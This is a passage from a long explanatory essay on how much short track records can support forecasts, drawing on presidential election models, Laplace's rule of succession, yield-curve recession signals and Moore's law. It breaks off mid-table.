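This still assumes that Abramowitz chose the right variables. In 2000, his model and one by Thomas Holbrook both used approval, the economy and time in office, but they measured approval and the economy differently. Abramowitz forecast 53.2% of the two-party vote for Gore and Holbrook forecast 60.3%, but Gore got 50.3%.

In *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) built a model that allows for uncertainty about the weights, the choice of model, and how popular votes translate into electoral votes. Fitting it to elections from 1952 to 2012, they found that, with predictors of typical quality, a 95% interval should span about ±7 points nationally and ±10 points in a single state. They argue that most such forecasts overstate how much we can learn from past elections about the next one.

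Past forecasts suggest a similar range. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) averages the published forecasts of this kind for each election from 1992 to 2020. The averages missed by 0.1 to 5.0 points, with a typical (root-mean-square) miss of 2.6. A typical miss of that size over eight elections implies a 95% range of about ±6 points, even though averaging 6 to 16 models per election had already cancelled some of their individual errors.

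### Seven points is more than most winning margins

These ranges refer to vote share. If one party gains seven points of the two-party vote, the other loses seven, and the gap between them changes by 14.

Campbell's figures for the 34 elections from 1868 to 2004 show that the winner received an average of 56.0% of the two-party vote when a sitting president was running and 53.1% when none was. The winner got more than 57% in only ten of the 34. In the other 24, a forecast with a range of ±7 points would have included defeat even if it had predicted the winner's share exactly. No candidate reached 54% in any of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024.

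We can turn a forecast vote share into a chance of winning the popular vote if we assume that errors follow a bell curve. The narrower range in the table includes only the scatter of past results around the time-for-change equation.

| Forecast share | Chance of winning with a range of ±4.5 | Chance of winning with a range of ±7 |
|---|---|---|
| 49.2% | 36% | 41% |
| 51.5% | 74% | 66% |
| 53.1% | 91% | 81% |
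| 56.0% | 99.6% | 95% |

The wider range matters most when the forecast is for a moderate win. For a candidate forecast to get 53.1% of the vote, it raises the chance of defeat from 9% to 19%. The Electoral College adds further uncertainty, since Al Gore and Hillary Clinton both won the popular vote and lost the presidency.

### How long it takes to show skill

A forecaster might ask us to trust a good record instead of the arithmetic. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many elections such a record would need to cover, using assumptions that favour the forecaster: the forecaster's skill never changes, elections are independent, and the rival is a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin.

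After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time will be ahead of a coin-flipper with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, behind with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and otherwise level. The forecaster's chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after 24 elections.

| How often the forecaster is right | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
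| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

It takes even longer to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose the favourite in every election has an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89% and another 85%. Grimmer and colleagues compare them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the favourite wins, 0 if not). The 89% forecaster scores better if favourites have won more than 87% of the elections so far, because 87% is halfway between the two forecasts. Over 25 elections, luck typically moves the share of wins by about 6 points in either direction, three times the distance from 89% to 87%. The better forecaster would need 2,588 years of elections to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

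Grimmer and colleagues say that the average absolute error gives the same results as the Brier score, but under the formula in their appendix it does not. The 89% forecaster would be ahead on average absolute error as soon as favourites had won more than half the elections. This is a flaw in the measure, because a forecaster who always gave the favourite a 100% chance would score even better. The figure of 2,588 years is correct for the Brier score.

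This number is less damning than it sounds, because hardly anyone would act differently on 85% than on 89%. The comparison with a forecaster who always says 50% matters more, and it takes only 28 years for the 89% forecaster. But that still requires seven elections in a row under unchanged conditions, and American politics can change a lot in that time.

### What one result teaches

When a forecaster gives the winner an 89% chance, the outcome is

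0.89/0.50 = 1.78

times as likely under that forecast as under a coin-flipper's. Someone who thought it an even bet that the forecaster knew more than the coin-flipper should move from 50% to 64%. It would take six correct calls in a row, or 24 years of elections, to push the odds past 20 to 1. A wrong call counts 0.50/0.11, or about 4.5 to 1, against the forecaster, which cancels more than two correct ones.

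The Keys don't come with probabilities, but treating each call as an 89% forecast shows how much the argument about 2016 matters. Nine correct calls and two misses would favour Lichtman over a coin-flipper by 1.78⁹ × 0.22², or about 9 to 1. Ten correct calls and one miss would favour him by about 70 to 1, so changing what the 2016 forecast was about makes the evidence look about eight times as strong.

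Coin-flipping is also too weak a benchmark. Smith notes that from 1984 to 2020 the polls correctly predicted nine of the ten winners, as many as the Keys did. PollyVote's *Keys to the White House* quotes Gelman, Hullman, Wlezien and Morris, who argue that landslides such as 1984 are so easy to predict that they provide almost no information. They also argue that a model deserves no more credit for picking the winner of a near-tie such as 2000 than for calling a coin toss. So several of the eleven elections since 1984 hardly test the Keys.

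One election can still discredit a forecaster who was far too confident. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (Gelman, 2024), Andrew Gelman recalls that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30% chance in 2016 and The New York Times gave him 15%. Trump's victory favoured FiveThirtyEight by only 2 to 1, which Gelman calls "just one roll of the dice". Other forecasters had given Clinton a 99% chance, and the result favoured FiveThirtyEight over them by 30 to 1. Gelman concludes that past performance can eliminate such extreme forecasts, but that ranking the reasonable ones could take hundreds of years of elections.

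### Why 50 states are not 50 events

Forecasters who predict each state separately get 200 results from four elections, but these provide less evidence than 200 independent results would, because the errors in different states are related. If polls reach too few Trump voters in Wisconsin, they probably reach too few in Michigan as well. In 2024, Trump won all seven states that both campaigns considered close. A forecaster who had called all seven for him might have been right about only one thing, the direction of the national polling error.

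Grimmer and colleagues express this with a formula. Suppose a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and σ² is the variance of a single call scored as right (1) or wrong (0). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two states in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Including more states in a model reduces the error specific to individual states, but only more elections reduce the error that all states share in a given year. For example, adding counties or precincts doesn't help to average out a polling error that affects every state that year.

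The formula also gives the effective number of events, which is how many independent events would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For each election it is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between states (ρ) | What 50 states are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 events |
| 0.1 | 8.5 events |
| 0.2 | 4.6 events |
| 0.5 | 2.0 events |
| 1 | 1 event |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 200 results from four elections provide about as much information as 18 independent events, and adding more districts could not raise that above 20. Even these figures are too high, because the formula assumes that all states are equally hard to call, and some, such as Wyoming, are easy. A forecaster can also do well in 45 safe states and still misjudge the few that decide the election, so accuracy in the states does not guarantee accuracy about the national result.

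To test how much state results help in practice, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate 4,000 years of elections, state by state. They then compared a forecaster who knew this truth with several rivals. It took 84 years to reliably distinguish that forecaster from The Economist's 2020 forecast using the Brier score for states, and 1,208 years using the squared error in electoral votes. State results therefore help a great deal, but the wait is still 21 elections. The simulation also reran 2020 under identical conditions each time, whereas conditions change between real elections.

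### Vote shares say more than winners

Forecasters have a good reply to part of this, which is to judge a model by its error in vote share instead of by how many winners it picked. A model that predicts 52% when the result is 49% has picked the wrong winner but missed by only three points, while one that predicts 60% when the result is 51% has picked the right winner but missed by nine. According to PollyVote, Armstrong and Cuzán applied this idea to the Keys in 2006. Using elections back to 1860, they fitted a straight line that predicts the governing party's vote share from the number of true keys, and the average error was about two points. With this version, a dispute over one key shifts the forecast slightly instead of reversing it.

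By a rough calculation, it takes far fewer elections to identify the better of two forecasters if we record vote shares rather than only winners. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the other's have 4. Campbell reports that guessing a tie in every election from 1948 to 2004 would have missed the governing party's vote share by 4.5 points on average. If shares keep varying that much, the two forecasters would pick the popular-vote winner about 89% and 80% of the time. The evidence would typically favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1 after about a hundred elections if we recorded only winners, or about ten if we recorded vote shares.

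This reply is valid but limited. Ten elections still take 40 years, and telling an error of 2 points from one of 2.3 would take about 170 elections. The models also have only a small advantage when judged by vote share. The averaged forecasts from 1992 to 2020 missed by 2.1 points on average, while predicting an exact tie every time would have missed by 2.3, by the official results. The models have done much better than the tie prediction since 2008 and did worse before, but four elections in each period are too few to show whether they improved or were lucky.

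The small number of elections also weakens claims that polls are the better guide. Silver judged that models based on the economy and incumbency had performed very poorly since 1992. Grimmer and colleagues found that poll-based forecasts were closer to the result in 2008 and 2012, while the average of the other models was closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the two approaches had average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 points.

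### Does theory make up for the missing elections?

Campbell thinks critics ignore how much theory lies behind the regressions. Long before these models existed, political scientists had argued that voters punish governments for bad times, which is a good reason to take the models more seriously than Smith's weather regressions. Theory helps to exclude silly models, but Campbell admits that it leaves many practical choices open. The seven-point gap between Abramowitz and Holbrook shows how much those choices matter, and theory doesn't settle which sensible model to believe.

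His other defence is that most forecasters test their equations on elections left out of the fit. In such a test, the time-for-change model missed by 1.9 points on average and by 5.3 at most, while guessing a tie missed by 4.5 on average. This is useful evidence that the equation is not merely overfitted, but researchers had already seen most of these elections when they chose the variables.

Campbell's proposed improvement to his model is plausible, but the 15 elections provide little evidence for or against it. He suspected that voters give a new candidate only part of the credit or blame for the outgoing president's record. Only five of the elections had no sitting president in the race, too few to estimate how much, so he halved approval and growth in those years. The average miss in the out-of-sample test fell from 1.9 to 1.7 points, but the largest rose from 5.3 to 5.7.

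He suggests running the old and new versions of a model side by side for several elections, until real forecasts show which is better. This would also have been a good approach for the Keys in 2016. Lichtman could have published separate forecasts for the popular vote and the presidency before election day, and readers would now know which one had been right.

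## How should a base rate temper a model's forecast?

Investors normally earn more interest on ten-year US government bonds than on one-year ones. When the order reverses, economists say the yield curve has inverted. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018) tests a simple rule that predicts a recession within two years of an inversion. From 1955 to early 2018, the rule caught all nine recessions and gave one false alarm, so nine of its ten signals were right. The curve inverted again in late 2022.

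Taking the curve's record at face value would have put the chance of a recession at 90%. The base rate, which ignores the curve, was 28%. That is the share of months in that period that were followed by a new recession within two years, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which decides when US recessions begin and end. A sensible forecast lies somewhere between 28% and 90%.

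### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a short record should move a forecast. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, an English translation of a much older work, starts with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. If only one ball is white, the chance of this was 1/4. If both are white, it was certain. Laplace treats the two cases as equally likely beforehand, so their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5, and the next draw is white with probability

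1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

He then applied the same reasoning to an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from counting gaps on a line. Suppose we mark a random point on a line, then drop n more points at random, each one a trial that succeeds if the point lands to the left of the mark. The mark and the n points divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and before we know the positions, the next point is equally likely to land in any of them. After s successes, s + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the mark, so the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

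Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success at 10/12, or 83%, after nine successes in ten trials. Even ten out of ten gives only 11/12, or 92%. The naturalist Buffon would have put the chance of failure after ten successes at 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, but Laplace rejected this method. That is the chance that a fair coin lands heads ten times running, and it does not measure how often this particular event fails.

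Laplace's rule assumes that the probability of success is the same in every trial and that the trials are otherwise independent. As Laplace notes, if we change the coin at every throw, we can learn nothing about the next throw from earlier ones. The rule also assumes that we know nothing else about the event. Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what makes it rise. Knowing that somebody picked a forecasting rule out of hundreds should instead lower the odds we give it of being right next time.

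We can express other beliefs by imagining k earlier trials, a share b of which succeeded. The probability of another success is then

(s + k × b)/(n + k).

Laplace's rule has k = 2 and b = 1/2. The table shows how much the forecast after nine successes in ten trials depends on the imaginary trials.

| Imaginary earlier trials | Probability of another success |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1, half successful (the "Jeffreys prior") | 86% |
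| 2, half successful (Laplace) | 83% |
| 10, half successful | 70% |
| 10, of which 28% successful | 59% |
| 100, half successful | 54% |

After 90 successes in 100 trials, the same priors would give between 70% and 90%, and all but the last would give at least 84%. With ten trials, the prior can affect the forecast as much as the record does.

The formula is also a weighted average. The observed success rate gets a weight of n/(n + k), and b gets the rest. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage because it pulls the estimate part of the way towards a more cautious value.

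### Mixing the model with the base rate

Shrinkage of this kind depends only on the length of the record. A forecaster may also doubt the model because of how somebody found it, and the mixture formula allows for that:

P(event) = w × (model's probability) + (1 − w) × (base rate).

Here w is the probability that the model is sound. The ferry owner used this formula when she gave her snow rule an even chance of being real. If a model gives 95% and the base rate is 30%, then w = 0.5 gives

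0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%,

and w = 0.8 gives 0.76 + 0.06 = 82%. With w = 0.8 the answer can't exceed 86%, even if the model gives 100%. Anyone who wants to claim 95% with this base rate must be at least 93% sure that the model is sound.

Strictly, the second term should use the probability of the event if the model is unsound. The base rate only approximates that probability, and the approximation can be poor. For example, if the yield curve stopped predicting recessions because the central bank now responds to every inversion by cutting interest rates, recessions might be rarer than usual after an inversion.

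### How large should w be?

Bayes' rule shows how a record should change w. It is easiest to write with odds, which are the probability that the model is sound divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record if sound)/P(record if unsound).

If a sound rule is right 90% of the time and an unsound one 50%, the chance of exactly nine hits in ten is 38.7% for the sound rule and just under 1% for the unsound one. Nine hits in ten therefore multiplies the odds that the rule is sound by about 40. If the forecaster tested only one rule and gave it an even chance of being sound beforehand, w, the probability that it is sound, rises to 98%.

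If she searched M unrelated rules, and there was an even chance that one of them was sound, each rule had a prior probability of only 1/(2M) of being sound. The last column of the table again uses a model forecast of 95% and a base rate of 30%.

| Rules searched | w before the record | w after nine hits in ten | Mixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 93% |
| 5 | 10% | 82% | 83% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 50% | 63% |
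| 200 | 0.25% | 9% | 36% |

So w = 0.8 is about right for a rule picked from five, and w = 0.5 for one picked from twenty. These figures assume that an unsound rule is right half the time. With a base rate of 30%, such a rule could be right 58% of the time by luck, like the unrelated election rule described earlier. Nine hits in ten would then multiply the odds by only 12, and w for the rule picked from twenty would be 0.24.

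Knowing the mechanism raises w mainly by ruling out candidate rules. If it leaves only two of the twenty plausible, w rises from 50% to 93%. If it only raises the chance that one of the twenty is sound from 50% to 90%, w reaches 65%. New events help about as much as ruling out rules. If the rule picked from the twenty gets nine of the next ten events right, w rises to 98%.

### When a flaw is likelier than the event

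With only ten past events, w is often far enough below 1 for the base rate to matter. When a forecast is extreme, even a tiny chance of a flaw can outweigh the forecast itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. The example assumes a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

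The chance of a flaw assumed in "Probing the Improbable" is not pessimistic. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. It also examines a 1999 analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. That analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

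The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument does not mean the true risk is high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem about a later collider. A physicist had put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that some part of his reasoning was wrong.

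Ord and colleagues separate three ways for an argument to fail: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. At Parkfield the calculation was correct, but the forecast failed because the model assumed that an earthquake could not be late.

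Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could in general just as well lower a probability as raise it, but a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubt nearly always lowers a forecast close to 100%. If a model gives 99.9%, the base rate is 30% and the model has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that the event doesn't happen is 3.6%, which is 36 times the 0.1% the model implies.

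They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. This is true of a careful argument with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, but not of a rule that somebody picked from twenty because it matched ten events, which has about a one in two chance of a flaw.

The suggested remedy is to add a second, independent argument, so that both would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. The ground surveys and the earthquake record at Parkfield were not independent in this way, because they agreed partly through a shared assumption.

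### The yield curve in 2022

The yield curve illustrates the mixture formula well because its record is impressive but includes an exception. The table lists the inversions since 1955 and what followed each one.

| Inversion | What followed |
|---|---|
| Nine, before the recessions that began in 1957, 1960, 1969, 1973, 1980, 1981, 1990, 2001 and 2007 | A recession, 6 to 24 months after the curve inverted |
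| 1966 | A slowdown, but no official recession |
| 2019 | A recession from February 2020, when the pandemic arrived |
| 2022 to 2024 | No official recession by the end of the two years |

It is unclear how to count 2019. The rule was right, but bond investors can hardly have foreseen the virus. Laplace's rule gives 83% if we leave 2019 out and 85% if we count it as a success, so the choice makes little difference.

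One way to get a cleaner record is to count the slowdown after 1966 as a success, although slowdowns are more common than recessions and much harder to define. Another is to date the signal from when the curve returns to normal, as the investment newsletter Crisis Investing does in *Every Time This Has Happened Since 1978, the Recession Was Already Starting*. The newsletter sets aside a brief inversion in 1998 as "the exception that proves the rule", on the grounds that a financial panic caused it. It lists six other returns to normal between 1980 and 2019 that happened near a recession, but in 1980 and 1981 the recession had begun three months before the supposed signal.

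The value of w depends on how freely economists searched for the signal and how well they understood the mechanism. They could compare the spread with many other indicators, and the San Francisco Fed's *Information in the Yield Curve about Future Recessions* describes a debate about which pair of interest rates to use. But the signal is more credible because its threshold of zero is a natural one and because the spread had also predicted recessions in Germany and Canada. It also has plausible mechanisms, since long-term rates fall relative to short-term rates when investors expect a weak economy, and a flat curve makes it less profitable for banks to borrow short-term and lend long-term. However, the San Francisco Fed says it is hard to pinpoint which mechanism matters. A value of w between 0.5 and 0.8 seems reasonable. With 83% for the signal and a base rate of 28%, this gives a chance of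 between 56% and 72% that a recession would follow the 2022 inversion.

Noahpinion, an economics blog, dates the inversion to November 2022, and no recession had come by November 2024, when the two years ended. By the blog's measure, which compares ten-year and two-year bonds, the inversion lasted 26 months and was the deepest since 1981. Chinn (2026), in the blog post *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (30 September 2026), calls it a false positive. His calculation assumes that no recession had begun by August 2026, which he had to assume because the NBER usually takes months to date a recession. A defender of the rule could also count the two years from the end of the inversion, which would extend the deadline to late 2026.

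A single miss should lower w considerably. The chance of no recession was 17% if the signal was sound and 72% if only the base rate applied, so someone who started at w = 0.8 should drop to 0.48. The signal has now been right nine times in eleven, which lowers its success rate under Laplace's rule from 83% to 77%. Their forecast after the next inversion would be about 52%, down from 72%. That is still nearly twice the base rate, so the signal remains worth watching.

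Chinn's recession model shows how sensitive such models are to recent events. When he fitted it to the years from 1960 to 2018 and counted any probability above 33% as a warning, it caught every recession from 1960 onwards except the pandemic one. When he added the later years and refitted it, it missed the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007 and still gave a false alarm for 2024.

Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarizes a paper by Chinn and Laurent Ferrara that tests several explanations for the miss, while allowing that it may have been chance. Adjusting for the extra return that investors demand on long-term bonds hardly helped. Adding the debt-service ratio, the share of their income that borrowers spend on debt payments, removed the false alarm.

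The debt-service ratio could easily be an addition made to rescue a failed rule, but other economists had proposed it by 2020, before the miss, and it also worked in a second country. In Germany, where the curve inverted in December 2022, the basic model gave a 70% chance of recession, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). Adding the ratio removed that false alarm as well. However, the two misses came at the same time, after the same worldwide rise in interest rates, so they are weaker evidence than two independent tests. The post also mentions that the German signal could be rescued by arguing that Germany did have a recession in 2023 and 2024. One economist describes the period that way, but neither of the two bodies whose dating the post cites has declared a recession.

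### Which base rate?

The 28% figure came from one set of past months, and other sets are just as defensible, which is known as the reference class problem. Each figure in the table is the share of months followed by the start of a new recession within two years, based on the NBER's dates.

| Reference class | Base rate |
|---|---|
| All months from 1983 to February 2018 | 17% |
| All months from 1955 to February 2018 | 28% |
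| The same months, without those already in a recession | 31% |
| All months from December 1854 to February 2018 | 40% |

The period since 1983 is the most like today, but it contains only three recessions before 2018, so its 17% rate is very uncertain. The period since 1854 contains 33, many of them in an economy of farms and railways without a central bank. No formula can determine how much similarity to give up for more cases, so the choice of period is a matter of judgement. But the economy was not in a recession in late 2022, which is a good reason to prefer 31% to 28%.

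The ten inversions up to 2018 are also a reference class, a narrow one with nine recessions. The mixture formula weighs this small class of very similar cases against a large class of loosely similar ones. The large class is less informative than its 758 months suggest, because those months contain the same nine recessions.

Disagreement about the base rate affects the forecast less than it might seem. With w = 0.8, moving from the lowest base rate in the table to the highest raises the forecast for 2022 from 70% to 75%. With w = 0.5, it raises the forecast from 50% to 62%. A forecaster can calculate the forecast for each reasonable class and report the range. She should list the classes first, or she may be tempted to keep only the one that gives the answer she expected.

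Comparing a model with the wrong base rate is a worse mistake. The San Francisco Fed also fitted a curve that estimates the probability of recession from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When the gap is zero, the curve gives a 24% chance that the economy will be in recession 12 months later. This doesn't contradict the rule that was right nine times in ten, because that rule allows a recession to start at any time within two years. The right base rate for the 24% is the share of all months spent in recession, about 13%.

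### Does tempering make forecasts more accurate?

Most of the evidence comes from elections, where forecasters predict a vote share instead of a probability. Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, compared 452 expert forecasts of the four US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016 with the average of the polls on the same day. He then added the average forecast of five regression models, including Abramowitz's. He treats this average as a reference-class forecast because it estimates how a generic candidate would do in such conditions.

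Experts missed the vote share by 1.6 points on average, polls by 1.5 and the regression models by 3.2. The equally weighted average of all three missed by only 1.2. Including the regression models, though they were the least accurate, helped make the average's error 24% lower than the experts' and 19% lower than the polls'.

An average of forecasts can beat each of them when they miss in opposite directions. If one forecast is 1 point too high and another is 2.5 points too low, their average is only 0.75 points too low. When the result lies between two forecasts, their average beats the better forecast if the worse forecast's error is less than three times as large. In 2004 and 2016 the regression models erred towards the Republicans while polls and experts erred towards the Democrats, and the combined forecast beat both polls and experts. In 2008 and 2012 all three erred in the same direction,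 and the combined forecast did not beat both. The 452 forecasts cover only four elections, so the percentages could easily have been different, and the arithmetic of opposite errors is a stronger reason to expect combining to help.

Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?*, tested shrinkage more directly on 18 election models from nine countries. They reduced all the weights in each regression by a fraction d, which they call damping. Because they measured each predictor from its average, a regression with no weights left simply gives the average past vote. Damping by d therefore gives

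(1 − d) × (model's forecast) + d × (average past vote),

which is the mixture formula with w = 1 − d. They scored each version by leave-one-out testing. The table shows how damping changed the error of four of the models, and the median for all 18.

| Model | R² | 10% damping | 50% damping | 100% damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeau and Blais, Canada | 0.54 | −4% | −18% | −33% |
| Cameron and Crosby, Australia | 0.24 | −3% | −12% | −14% |
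| Holbrook, US | 0.83 | −4% | +19% | +79% |
| Abramowitz, US | 0.91 | 0% | +53% | +157% |
| Median of all 18 | 0.80 | −3% | +20% | +75% |

Damping by 10% slightly improved 12 of the models and hurt three, but heavy damping made most of them much worse. The final version of the study, *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, extended the test to 19 models and ten countries. Damping by 10% reduced the error by 2% on average, and damping by more than 20% increased it.

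Full damping, which replaces the model's forecast with the average past vote, reduced the error for five of the 18 models. These five had the lowest R², from 0.19 to 0.73. The eight US models fitted more closely, and all of them lost accuracy under heavy damping. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to stay near the base rate, even though a close fit is weak evidence for a model when somebody has searched for it.

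The test probably understates how much damping real forecasts need, because many modellers had revised a model after it predicted an election wrongly, and leave-one-out testing does not undo those revisions.

Combining rival models helped much more. The eight US models missed by 2.30 points on average over 15 elections, while the average of their forecasts missed by 1.48. Even the best of the eight, which nobody could have identified beforehand, missed by 1.76. Combining the two Australian models improved accuracy by 14%. Equal weights are usually good enough. *Combining forecasts* (2014) cites a review of more than two hundred papers that found them hard to beat with more complex weights.

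Giving two forecasts equal weight often helps because rival models often contain different information. The average past vote contains no information about the coming election, which is why moving a regression halfway to it usually hurt. Someone who doubts a model should therefore look first for a second forecast based on other facts, and then use the base rate to allow for any remaining doubt. In 2022, for example, a forecaster could have checked the yield curve against borrowers' debt payments, as some economists had already recommended.

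## How far ahead can a short trend be extended?

Two accurate measurements of a growing or shrinking quantity, taken six years apart, are enough to estimate its yearly rate of change. We can learn almost nothing from two elections, because an event with only two possible outcomes adds just one success or failure to the record. The same is true of each inverted yield curve, which a recession either follows or doesn't. But if a trend has never changed pace, we can't use its record to predict when it will.

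### Moore's line through five points

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, each showing the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Moore recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that the first point was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a laboratory device with about 60 components. Sixty is close to 2⁶, so the number had doubled about once a year for six years. Ten more doublings would give 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, components by 1975, the figure he published in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965).

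He also checked whether anybody could build such a chip. With the dimensions already in use, 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch, and most wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) were at least an inch across. He argued that flat circuits had enough surface to stay cool, and that no physical barrier prevented manufacturers from making nearly every chip work. These checks ruled out some obvious reasons for the growth to stop before 1975, but they could not show that it would continue at the same rate.

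In the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), Moore recalls nine doublings over the decade instead of ten. His forecast was therefore too high by about a factor of two, which is very good for a thousandfold extrapolation. The comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because he had forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, his 1975 paper, plots complex chips instead, and the last point on its graph is a memory chip that his new company, Intel, was still working on.

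In the same paper, Moore split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20, and finer lines about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", such as removing wasted space. The newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from this source. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the figures and forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

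Moore predicted the new rate correctly but misjudged when it would begin. He expected the new memory chips to keep the yearly doubling going for about five more years. But the chips lost data when stray radiation hit them, Intel gave up on them, and growth slowed at once. Five extra years at the old rate would have made the forecast for 1980 too high by a factor of 2^2.5, or nearly six. Moore made this mistake even though he knew why growth had to slow and worked at the company making the chips.

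Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate statement only because people kept revising it. The doubling time went from one year to two, and a popular version says 18 months. Memory chips replaced microprocessors on the graph because microprocessors would have fallen below the curve. Similar revisions preserved the Redskins Rule, although chips really did improve enormously. The industry also helped the forecast come true, which can't happen with a forecast about a geological fault. Moore describes how companies noticed that a new generation of technology arrived every three years, and then aimed for two years to get ahead of their competitors.

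### Forecasts that few people remember

Moore's forecast is famous because it worked. In 1964, a panel of executives had made several other forecasts about the same industry. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates (simple switching circuits) a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore points out that, together, these forecasts imply the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous, but Haggerty's figure turned out to be far too low, and the industry achieved what Knowles had forecast.

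One of Moore's extrapolations failed badly. In 1975 he wrote that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would keep growing. A colleague later told him that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers when Moore told the story.

Moore's success is poor evidence that trend forecasts are reliable in general, just as the one election rule in a thousand that was right ten times in a row is poor evidence that such rules are reliable. A fairer test needs a large set of trends chosen without regard to whether their forecasts had worked.

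### Future shocks and a misjudged rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They worked with the natural logarithm of the cost, y, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In their model, y changes every year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

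y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock.

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 15%, the next change starts from the higher price. A line fitted through all the points would treat the effect of the shortage as temporary, much as Bakun and Lindh's line assumed that an early earthquake would not shift the dates of later ones. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

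Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes and wants to forecast the cost τ years from now. She estimates μ as the average of the m changes. This average is the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values of y. She then adds τ times this average to the latest value of y.

The shocks of the next τ years will push the cost away from her forecast. They are independent, so their variances add up to τK². Her estimate of μ is also a little off, since an average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), and the typical error is

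K × √(τ + τ²/m).

For one year ahead, the square root becomes √(1 + 1/m), the same factor as for the next ice date on the lake.

| Years ahead (τ) | Factor with 5 years of data | Factor with 20 years of data | Factor if the rate were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
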